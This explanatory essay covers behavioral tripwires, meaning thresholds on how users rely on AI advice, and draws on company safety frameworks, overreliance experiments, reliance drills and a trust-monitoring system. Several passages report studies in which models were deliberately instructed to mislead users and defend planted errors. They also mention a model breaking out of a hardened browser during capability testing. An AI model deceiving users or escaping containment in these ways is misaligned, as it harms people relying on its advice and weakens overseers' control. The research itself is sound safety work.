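# Behavioral Tripwires: Using Thresholds from User Studies to Restrict AI Deployment

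## Behavioral tripwires and capability thresholds explained

A behavioral tripwire is a commitment to restrict an AI system if a stated measure of how people behave with it crosses a stated threshold. Imagine an AI adviser that answers the public's tax questions and is sometimes wrong. The company that sells it, or a regulator, could commit to restricting it if users accept its wrong advice more than 30% of the time. The adviser and the rule are invented, but researchers do measure how often people follow bad advice from AI systems.

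The word "tripwire" is already used in the debate over capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that, once reached, call for stronger safeguards or a halt to release. The largest AI companies have safety policies based on these thresholds. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A behavioral tripwire concerns what people do with a model rather than what the model can do, and establishing this takes different evidence.

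### The six parts of a tripwire

The 30% rule can be stated in one sentence, but two teams could adopt it in good faith and reach opposite verdicts on the same product. A usable rule has six parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What to count | Of the cases in which the adviser is wrong, the share in which the user follows it |
| Population | Whose behavior, on which tasks, with which version of the product | Adults who prepare their own taxes, on a fixed mix of ordinary questions, with the adviser as sold |
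| Threshold | The number | 30% |
| Decision rule | How data turn into a verdict | Show 400 people one wrong answer each; the tripwire fires if more than 120 follow it |
| Consequence | What happens when it fires | The adviser stops giving recommendations and only links to official guidance, until a new trial comes in at 30% or lower |
| Enforcer | Who checks the result and can impose the consequence | An outside auditor runs the trial and the tax authority can order the change |

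Other parts of a tripwire, such as the choice of participants and questions, can affect the outcome as much as the threshold, which tends to get more attention. A rate of thirty percent among accountants is a different finding from the same rate among first-time filers, so a company that may pick its participants afterwards can largely determine its result. The questions matter too, because hardly anyone will accept the wrong answers in the trial if they are absurd.

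The decision rule sets the burden of proof, so rules with the same 30% threshold can lead to different outcomes. Suppose 132 of the 400 people, or 33%, follow the wrong advice. The tripwire in the table fires. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of between four and five percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 38%. A rule that required 95% confidence that the true rate is above 30% would not fire. If instead the company had to show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 30%, the adviser would face restriction at 33%, and also at 27%.

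The consequence can be any deployment restriction, such as blocking a launch, rolling back an update, removing a single feature or limiting access to a narrower group of users. A short statement of a tripwire can easily omit who enforces it. If the company that sells the adviser also runs the trial, interprets the results and decides what to do, the 30% rule is a statement of intent, possibly a sincere one, that nobody outside the company can enforce.

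### Switch rate, reliance rate and wrong-advice acceptance

"How much people rely on the AI" can mean several things, and three fractions measure most of them. The fractions come from simple experiments in which a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer.

- Switch rate: of the cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
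- Reliance rate: of all cases, the share in which the person's final answer follows the AI's advice.
- Wrong-advice acceptance: of the cases where the AI's advice was incorrect, the share in which the person followed it. Researchers commonly use it as a measure of overreliance.

Here are ten invented cases in which the possible answers are A and B.

| Case | First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Correct answer |
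|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | A | A | A |
| 6 | A | A | A | A |
| 7 | A | A | A | B |
| 8 | A | B | A | A |
| 9 | B | A | B | B |
| 10 | A | B | A | A |

The person's final answer matched the AI's advice in cases 1 to 7, so the reliance rate is 7/10, or 70%. The person first disagreed with the AI in six cases (2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10) and switched to its answer in three of them, so the switch rate is 3/6, or 50%. The advice was wrong in cases 7 to 10 and the person followed it once, so wrong-advice acceptance is 1/4, or 25%.

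The 30% rule leaves this adviser unchanged. If the rule had used "switch rate" or "reliance rate" instead, the same ten answers would have triggered it. That would have been an odd reason to restrict the adviser, because all three switches went from a wrong answer to a right one.

The reliance rate also mixes influence with prior agreement. In the table, the person agreed with the AI from the start in 40% of cases and never switched away. In the other 60%, the person disagreed at first and switched to the AI's side half the time. The reliance rate is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An adviser that mostly tells people what they already think will have a high reliance rate even if it never changes anyone's mind.

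In case 7, the person already held the wrong answer and the AI confirmed it. The definition above counts this as accepting wrong advice, although the AI did not change the answer. Counting only the errors that the AI introduced would leave cases 8, 9 and 10, where wrong-advice acceptance is zero. Which version is better depends on what the rule is for. A tax adviser that confirms a mistake has arguably failed its user about as badly as one that suggests it, which is a fair reason to include case 7. But the author of the rule has to decide whether to include it in advance.

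Each of the three rates also requires different data. The switch rate requires the person's first answer, which experimenters can ask for but ordinary products rarely collect. Wrong-advice acceptance requires someone to know the correct answer. The reliance rate requires neither, which makes it the easiest to compute and probably the least informative about harm.

### If-then commitments

The companies' capability thresholds belong to a wider class of promises called if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. Karnofsky's example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass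 destruction. Before releasing such a model, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) focused on the tripwires themselves.

By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this sort, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Karnofsky observed that the companies had given little explanation of how they chose their tripwires, and proposed some criteria. A capability should connect to a plausible threat, might emerge relatively soon, and should be described specifically enough to guide the design of a test. It has to carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The risk also has to be hard to remedy,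 because a developer with a quick, cheap fix can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible and doesn't need an elaborate commitment.

The tax adviser fails at least the last of these tests, and most likely the one about damage too. A company could add a warning or switch off a feature within days. So a behavioral tripwire needs a different argument from Karnofsky's. The argument could be that once a product is earning money, its sellers will find reasons to treat an unwelcome 33% as acceptable, and a threshold fixed beforehand makes that harder.

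Karnofsky also paired tripwires with what the paper calls limit evals, the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in principle. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through all of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Most tests in 2024 were far easier. A model that fails an easy test is clearly far from the tripwire, but passing one is little evidence that it is close, and models start to pass these tests as they improve. A model that passes the limit eval might still fall short in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show it, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though the model has the capability.

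Five of the paper's six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. The sixth concerns persuasion, which Karnofsky would measure by effect per dollar, for instance how many people change their vote for a given amount of spending. This tripwire therefore measures an AI capability by counting changes in human behavior. The paper explicitly leaves aside enforcement, transparency and accountability.

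### How the companies use thresholds now

Anthropic has since loosened its if-then commitments. Early versions of its policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research group GovAI. A rewrite in February 2026 changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, lists four thresholds and, for each, the mitigations Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide mitigations on its own, because a careful developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model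 and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but they need the approval of the board and of a separate trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with other developers.

Some of these thresholds include numbers, but deciding whether one has been crossed still takes judgment. The threshold for automated research is crossed if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include automation. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that it was getting harder to answer confidently and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

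OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. Reaching one of these scores prompts an internal Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the evidence and make a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

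This system had its most serious use so far in the late summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its coming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it would revise the framework. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, a second test on 20 newer flaws, and sessions in which experts watched the model break out of a hardened browser. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records, it released the model broadly. Crossing the threshold therefore delayed OpenAI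 by some weeks and brought real restrictions, and the company itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels below them, for harm that is significant but not severe. Separate alert thresholds give early warning that a model may be approaching a critical level. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* shows that the company was still assessing models against both kinds of level in October 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the new levels but points out that the framework does not identify who can block a deployment, so it lacks the enforcer, one of the six parts.

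### Human behavior and model output

The evidence on Astra included nothing about what ordinary users did with it, and none was needed, because capability tests are meant to find the most a model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI runs them at the strongest settings, with the best available tools and on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and even then treats the result as a lower bound. A trial of the tax adviser would instead have to test the product as sold, with its warnings and usual phrasing, on the kind of people who will use it at tax time and under ordinary conditions. A very strong model can pass such a trial while a weak one fails because its answers sound confident.

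A tripwire is behavioral if the number that crosses the threshold measures what people choose to do with the system. Studies with human participants do not always measure this. Karnofsky's limit eval includes an amateur, and uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than a comparison group does without it, but both use participants to find out what the model makes possible.

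The word "behavior" can be confusing here because AI companies mostly use it for what the model does. When OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious "misaligned behavior" as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, it means Astra's behavior. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is also a measure of model output. Such scores are cheap and quick to produce, and a company may use one as a stand-in for human behavior. For the tax adviser, the stand-in might be the share of its wrong answers that carry no caveat, or the verdict of a second AI model playing a user. Either might track wrong-advice acceptance quite well, but someone would have to check that against real people, because neither measures whether a person accepted the advice.

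A company can measure how people actually behave either before release or during use. Before release, it can recruit participants and plant wrong answers on purpose, so it knows exactly which advice was bad. But the setting is artificial, because nobody's own tax return is at stake. During use, the company can observe real users with real money at stake, but it can hardly give them false advice as a test. It has to wait for errors to be discovered, perhaps when the tax authority rejects a return, and it will never hear of many of them. A tripwire based on a trial can stop a launch, while one based on usage data can only limit or withdraw something that people already have.

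OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that sets out how the company meets its legal duties, suggests that monitoring models after release may suit harmful manipulation better than testing them beforehand. Harmful manipulation means using models to distort people's behavior, for example in influence campaigns. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The document has measurable tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation.

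None of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use to classify their models is a switch rate, a reliance rate or a rate of wrong-advice acceptance. The closest in wording is an entry in Anthropic's "Capability or usage threshold" list, which applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have broad access to sensitive assets. But that entry concerns how far an organisation depends on its AI systems, and it has no number. Scope explains part of the gap. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and in 2025 it removed persuasion as a category because the risk did not fit that definition. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other harms elsewhere. Bad tax advice that a third of users believe would fall outside both. This comparison covers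 only three companies, and another, perhaps one that sells a medical or legal adviser, may have committed to such a threshold.

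## Switch rates and reliance rates in advice experiments

Psychologists measured how people take advice long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers borrowed their experimental design. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) calls it the judge-advisor framework. A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Studies with an AI advisor became common around 2020. Most used systems that output a single label, such as "approve" or "reject", and experiments with conversational AI are more recent.

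### The standard experiment

In an experiment with the tax adviser, a participant reads a question, such as whether a home office is deductible, and answers it alone, often with a confidence rating. The participant then sees the adviser's answer and gives a final answer, either keeping the first one or changing it. The experimenter knows the correct answer and has usually decided beforehand which advice will be wrong.

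Some experimenters leave out the first answer and show the question and the advice together. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer this version because many real decisions involve no independent first answer and people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. However, a switch rate can't be calculated without a first answer.

Numerical answers need another measure, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the difference between their first estimate and the advice. A user who expects a deduction of $1,000, is advised that it is $2,000 and claims $1,600 has a weight of advice of 600/1,000, or 0.6. A rule about "accepting" wrong advice would have to specify whether a weight of 0.6 counts as accepting it.

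### Experiments with conversational AI

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used the standard design with a large language model as the adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with the model for up to five minutes each before updating their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested how much that track record mattered. The first experiment included 123 undergraduates after exclusions and told them after each conversation whether their updated answer was right. The second gave no feedback but was otherwise identical.

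With feedback, the consistently helpful models persuaded participants 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the helpful models and 48% for the wrong ones, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. A 30% cutoff on these persuasion rates would restrict the consistently wrong models in the version without feedback but allow them in the version with it. The version without feedback is probably closer to tax advice, where a user may learn of a mistake a year later or never.

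In a further experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. These rates suggest that a human in the same role would also score well above zero, although they include correct advice and so don't measure overreliance. A rule that restricts an AI adviser for a rate human advisers also reach would need further justification.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the highest rate of wrong-advice acceptance in this group of studies. Its three experiments included more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time, as Shaw told PsyPost in *High trust in AI leaves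 individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy was about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and roughly 31% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure covers only trials in which participants consulted the chatbot, which they did in just over half of all trials. If they consulted it equally often when its advice was wrong, they followed wrong advice in somewhat more than 40% of the trials where it was available. Both figures are above 30%, but a company with a less persuasive product could pass or fail depending on whether the rule also counts trials in which people didn't consult the chatbot.

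The choice of participants also affects measured reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited through the online panel Prolific on tutoring decisions. The panel members relied on wrong suggestions more than the tutors did, both overall and in most of the formats in which the AI presented them. Online panels are convenient, but a trial that used one to assess a product for professionals would probably overstate how often those professionals would rely on wrong suggestions.

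#### The 77-person study

In most of these experiments, the participant chooses between two options. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people from two universities more open-ended tasks, with 15 minutes per task, and planted plausible errors in the model's output.

- In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the model and once without. The model recommended a wrong ranking and defended it with invented reasons.
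- In the summary task, they condensed a 700-word article about sneezing. The model's version contained 11 altered facts.
- In the trip task, they planned a visit to Copenhagen. The model's suggestions contained 20 errors that a web search could expose, such as false admission prices.

The researchers told the model to stand by its errors if a participant challenged them. Participants did worse on the quiz with the model than without it, as the researchers expected given the model's wrong ranking.

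In the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score is the number of planted errors in the participant's final text divided by the number planted. A person who keeps 4 of the 11 planted errors scores 36%. This measure resembles wrong-advice acceptance, but a person can also score low by writing very little, since a two-sentence summary has no room for 11 errors.

For the quiz score, Liu and colleagues instead subtract each person's score without the model from their score with it, then rescale the differences so that the least affected participant gets 0 and the most affected gets 1. A quiz score of 0.3 therefore describes a person's position within this group. If every participant's losses were half as large, all the scores would stay the same. This suits the researchers' aim of finding out how heavy and light reliers behave, but a fixed cutoff could not be based on it.

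### Why a better adviser can have a higher switch rate

A switch rate depends on how readily users change their minds and how often the AI adviser is right when they disagree with it. Suppose users switch to the adviser's answer in 70% of disagreements where it is right and 40% where it is wrong. These users have some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much. They would switch more often with an adviser that was right in more of the disagreements.

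| | Adviser right in 60 of 100 disagreements | Adviser right in 90 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right answer | 70% of 60 = 42 | 70% of 90 = 63 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 40% of 40 = 16 | 40% of 10 = 4 |
| Switch rate | 58% | 67% |

A tripwire set at a 60% switch rate restricts the second adviser but not the first, even though the second produces fewer harmful switches (4 rather than 16). The users in both columns are equally discerning, switching in 70% of disagreements when the adviser is right and 40% when it is wrong. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the adviser is right, the switch rate is 0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.3*q*. With these users, the tripwire therefore restricts any adviser that is right in more than two thirds of disagreements, and a company could comply by making its product less accurate.

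The perverse result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever users switch more readily to right answers than to wrong ones, a more accurate adviser has a higher switch rate. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, also object that the switch rate ignores whether a switch was for the better. They add that it discards every case where the user and the adviser initially agreed, which leaves less data and a wider margin of error.

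The reliance rate has a similar defect. Schoeffer and colleagues take an AI that is right in 7 of 10 recommendations and a person who follows 7 of them. If the person follows the seven correct ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If the person follows all three wrong ones and four of the correct ones, only four decisions are right. A 70% reliance rate can therefore go with an accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who followed 70% of the recommendations but couldn't tell good advice from bad would be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% they would get by following every recommendation.

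### Three repairs

#### Separate right advice from wrong

The obvious fix is to report switches separately for correct and incorrect advice. Both advisers above would then score 70% for correct advice and 40% for incorrect advice, and a rule could be based only on the second number. Wrong-advice acceptance, the measure in the 30% rule, also counts incorrect advice separately, but it covers all cases rather than only disagreements.

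Campagner and colleagues sort every case by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right, which gives eight patterns. A right first answer followed by wrong advice and a wrong final answer is the clearest sign of harm, because the person would have been better off without the AI. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, calls this "changed-to-wrong" and lists it separately from "accept-on-wrong", which also includes people who were wrong from the start.

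Wrong-advice acceptance also doesn't count good advice that people reject, so people who ignore the AI completely will score close to zero. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, two changes to a system, such as two styles of explanation, each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct recommendations. If the AI is right 70% of the time, wrong-advice acceptance is 0% in the first case, where every mistake comes from rejecting good advice, and 100% in the second. The 30% rule would pass the first and restrict the second, although users make equally many mistakes with both.

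Professionals show a similar pattern. Campagner and colleagues analyzed four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions with AI support. In the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that a clinician used correct advice to fix one. A tripwire for overreliance would not have detected this underreliance, which was the main problem in that study.

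#### Compare with unaided performance

Some of the mistakes people make without AI will happen to match what an AI would have said. *AI Knows Best?* accounted for this with a control group that saw no AI suggestions. This group chose the wrong answers less often than people who saw the AI recommend them, and the difference is a fair estimate of the AI's effect. The 30% rule doesn't subtract these unaided mistakes, so if 25% of people get a question wrong on their own, they make up most of the 30% before the AI has influenced anyone.

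A comparison with unaided performance can also cover the whole product, including its good advice. Lee proposes "team gain", the difference in accuracy between people using the AI and either people alone or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues use an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the odds of a mistake are lower with the AI than without it.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 46% without the chatbot, 71% with right advice and 31% with wrong advice. If those rates held for any mixture of right and wrong advice, accuracy with a chatbot that is right in a share *q* of cases would be 0.31 + 0.40*q*, which exceeds 0.46 once *q* is above 37.5%. So a chatbot that was right half the time would have improved people's answers on average, even though those who consulted it accepted about 80% of its wrong advice.

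People can disagree about whether that should count in the chatbot's favor, depending on what they think a tripwire is for. A regulator that cares about the total number of mistakes would compare totals and let the chatbot stay. But the chatbot helps some people and misleads others, and someone who loses a deduction because of bad advice gains nothing from a stranger's correct return. On that view, it is reasonable to limit how often users accept wrong advice, even for a product that helps on balance.

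#### Separate reliance from decision quality

Schoeffer and colleagues propose separate numbers for how much and how well people rely on the AI. They calculate the best and worst final accuracy possible for a given AI accuracy and reliance rate. The quality score is where the person's accuracy falls between the two, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the ten-decision example, the range runs from 40% to 100%, so a person with 70% accuracy scores 0.5. The explanation style that made people follow only correct advice scores 1 and the other scores 0, although both led to the same final accuracy.

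The score is useful for finding out why a product fails, but it would be awkward as a trigger because a high score can accompany poor decisions. For example, a person might receive ten recommendations, follow one correct one, and override six correct ones and three wrong ones. Only four of the ten decisions are right, but the score is 1 because that is the best accuracy possible at that reliance rate.

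### What live use rarely supplies

All of these repairs work well in a laboratory. In ordinary use each one lacks something, and they all lack the correct answer.

| Repair | What it needs | What happens in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate right advice from wrong | The correct answer to each question | The company learns it late, for a few cases, or never |
| Count only errors the AI introduced | The correct answer and the user's first answer | Users ask before they have formed an answer |
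| Compare with unaided performance | Correct answers from a similar group without the AI | People who avoid the product differ from those who use it |
| Separate reliance from decision quality | The AI's accuracy, the reliance rate and final accuracy | The company has to estimate two of the three without an answer key |

A company doesn't know in real time which of its adviser's answers are wrong. If it did, it would correct them rather than measure how many users believed them. It can have experts check a sample of past answers to get the adviser's error rate. But it would still have to find out what the users who received those answers did next, and their final answers are on tax returns it may never see. Errors that surface through complaints or audits are unlikely to be typical.

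Switching and reliance are harder to measure in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the traditional measures fit language models poorly because an output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, the tax adviser might name the right form but the wrong deadline. A user who files the right form late has accepted some of the advice, and two reviewers could easily score the case differently.

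Liu and colleagues looked for a way to detect overreliance without an answer key. They logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and searched for patterns that go with high or low overreliance. In the trip task, participants with high overreliance pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the text afterwards, and were more likely to read the task carefully at the start. In the quiz, nine participants hesitated and questioned the model about its ranking but then accepted it, including one who wrote that the model "convinced me".

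A product could record such signals without knowing any correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest using them as "soft" triggers for mild interventions, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text so the user checks them. They don't claim to have enough data for a predictive model, and they list other explanations for the behavior, including time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise. Pasting whole paragraphs is also sensible when the paragraphs are right. The signals seem good enough to justify a reminder to check a figure, but a company forced to withdraw a product because of them would have good reason to object.

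### Reliance drills

Researchers can also get a known answer outside the laboratory by planting one. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organizations deliberately worsen the output of an AI system their staff use and observe whether anyone notices. They compare this to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails. The paper uses hypothetical cases and does not report drills in practice.

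Its definition of over-reliance is stricter than wrong-advice acceptance. A user is over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they "would solve more effectively on their own", so accepting a wrong answer doesn't count if the person could never have improved on it. A reliance drill is an exercise that tests for this behavior by making a real AI system less effective.

The simplest case in the paper involves medical students who use a language model for diagnosis. Their supervisor inserts a small but important mistake into some of the diagnoses and encourages the students to report any errors. A student who reports every mistake passes. One who misses a mistake has to stop, and the supervisor flags the student as possibly over-reliant. This standard is strict compared with a 30% limit, since a student who catches 90% of errors would pass a drill with ten errors only about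 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Altering answers by hand takes time, so Hunter and colleagues also show how to make the model produce wrong answers itself. They gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, a hidden instruction to mislead the user with a short, convincing explanation. When asked which heart disorder goes with a particular sound, the model answered aortic stenosis. Without the instruction, it usually gives the correct answer, atrial septal defect.

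A full drill has five steps. The investigators first decide how to impair the AI. Its mistakes can't be too obvious, but they have to be serious enough that following its advice is clearly worse than what the person would have done alone. If speed matters as well as accuracy, someone has to judge how large an error outweighs the time saved. The investigators then assess the risks and run the drill. Afterwards, they check for harm and correct it, and finally they address any over-reliance they found.

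The paper's longer example is an assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. The doctor can edit a draft or send it unchanged, and may be tempted to send it unread when busy. Doctors are generally accurate on their own, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health makes the draft worse than the doctor's own work. The investigators would plant such a mistake and see whether the doctor removes it. They would also need a reliable way to stop the email before the patient acted on it.

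That last requirement leads to the most serious objection, that a drill can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Hunter and colleagues say that an unannounced drill during normal work gives the most accurate picture, but a drill in a separate test environment is the safest. For hospitals, they suggest that a manager could secretly choose times that avoid emergencies, or that some doctors could be able to suspend all drills. They rule out live drills for nuclear command and control.

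Staff may also notice that a drill is under way, or tell each other about it. They will then check more carefully than usual, and the measured rate will be too low. For example, a supervisor who encourages the medical students to report errors has already told them to look for some. Secrecy makes the measurement better, but the paper warns that employees may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, that some may start to distrust good advice, and that others may turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. To address this, it proposes debriefing everyone afterwards.

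Drills are a much better source of tripwire data in workplaces than in consumer products. An accounting firm could plant errors in its own staff's copy of the tax adviser and catch them before anything reached the tax authority, but the company that sells the adviser to the public can't control what its users file. A firm that reported 20% acceptance would also have to publish the planted errors for outsiders to learn much from the number.

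When a user does badly in a drill, Hunter and colleagues recommend addressing the user before the product, with a warning and then perhaps a training course. If over-reliance is widespread, they suggest changing how the organization makes decisions and, as an extreme option, removing the AI from the workplace. Removing the AI is a deployment restriction, but they give no numerical threshold for it.

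### Where a cutoff could come from

The experiments give no particular reason to set the cutoff at 30%, but a cutoff can be derived from a decision about how much harm to tolerate. The rate at which wrong advice ends up in users' final answers is the share of advice that is wrong multiplied by the share of wrong advice that users accept. Suppose a regulator will tolerate 3 such errors per 100 questions. Acceptance of wrong advice can then be at most 30% if the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, 15% if it is wrong 20% of the time, and 60% if it is wrong 5% of the time. An adviser that is wrong less than 3% of the time would meet the target even if users accepted all its advice.

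Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, does this calculation in the other direction, from reliance to a minimum AI accuracy. The basic formula is

error = reliance × (1 − *A*),

where *A* is the AI's accuracy. Reliance itself depends on accuracy, on the nurse's experience *E* (years divided by ten) and on the complexity of the task *C* (from 0 to 1):

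reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC*.

For a novice on a highly complex task, *E* is 0 and *C* is 1. At an accuracy of 0.894, reliance is about 0.94 and the predicted error is 0.94 × 0.106, or just under 10%. So 0.894 is the minimum accuracy that meets a 10% error target for that group. When nurses with ten years' experience do simple tasks, the minimum for a 20% target is 0.539. Tajima concludes that a single accuracy benchmark can't govern all uses, and the same is true of a single behavioral cutoff.

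The individual numbers have much weaker support. Tajima fitted the first two coefficients to nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The other four coefficients are based on theoretical considerations. The error targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20% don't come from any validated benchmark. Tajima calls the resulting thresholds illustrative and says they need testing with nurses.

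The threshold that looks strictest also depends very little on the behavioral data. If every nurse followed every recommendation, reliance would be 1, and a 10% error target would require an accuracy of 0.90. The model gives 0.894 for novices. Tajima reports a narrow 95% confidence interval for this figure, 0.877 to 0.898, and explains that the formula forces accuracy close to 1 whenever the target is strict. Behavior matters a great deal for experienced nurses on simple tasks, where the threshold is 0.539 but would be 0.80 under total reliance. However, that result depends on coefficients that Tajima assumed.

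The basic formula also uses one reliance figure for both good and bad advice, so it has the same problem as the raw rates. Tajima tests a variant in which clinicians are better at catching wrong recommendations. If they follow wrong advice half as often as the basic model assumes, the minimum accuracy for novices on complex tasks, at a 20% target, drops from 0.779 to 0.516. How often clinicians accept wrong advice is therefore among the most important inputs, but the nine data points record only overall agreement or switching.

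Another variant also counts the mistakes that clinicians make when they override the AI. Experienced staff often override it on simple tasks. If their own judgment is right 70% of the time or less, the combined error can't fall below 10%, however accurate the AI is. Even with a perfect AI, they would still make mistakes when they rejected its advice, so restricting the AI would not fix the problem.

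A regulator could avoid choosing a tolerance by restricting the adviser if people make more mistakes with it than without it. This rule is lenient, as the example of the chatbot that is right half the time shows. For the 30% rule, the regulator would have to publish the tolerated error rate and the adviser's accuracy alongside the cutoff, and recalculate the cutoff whenever an update changed that accuracy.

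## Sampling noise and a trust monitor that triggered on most steps

The 30% rule compares the result of one trial with a fixed limit. Software can make a similar comparison after every answer a chatbot gives. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a test system that estimates how much a user trusts a chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot is, and starts a remedy when the two estimates differ by more than a set amount.

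Both estimates run from 0 to 1. The user's score starts from a questionnaire. After each answer, the user accepts or rejects it and fills in four short ratings, such as how reliable it seemed. The accept-or-reject decisions carry about 85% of the weight. If a user has accepted *r* answers and rejected *s*, the part of the score that comes from decisions is

(*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

where *a* is an assumed starting level of trust. With *a* at 0.5, a user who has accepted four answers and rejected one scores 5/7, or 0.71.

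The chatbot's score starts at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A hidden observer then changes the score. Before an answer appears, the observer can plant a flaw, correct one or add an explanation, and then records this as evidence for or against the chatbot and rates its severity. Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence, is used to turn the records into three shares of belief (trustworthy, untrustworthy and undecided). The score is the trustworthy share plus half of the undecided one. Ding and colleagues chose the weights during piloting rather than deriving them from data.

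The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, with the strictest threshold for the tasks with the highest stakes. If a user's score was too far above the chatbot's, the user saw a warning to check the output. If it was too far below, they saw a message that the system generally performs well. The observer could also make the model correct or explain itself.

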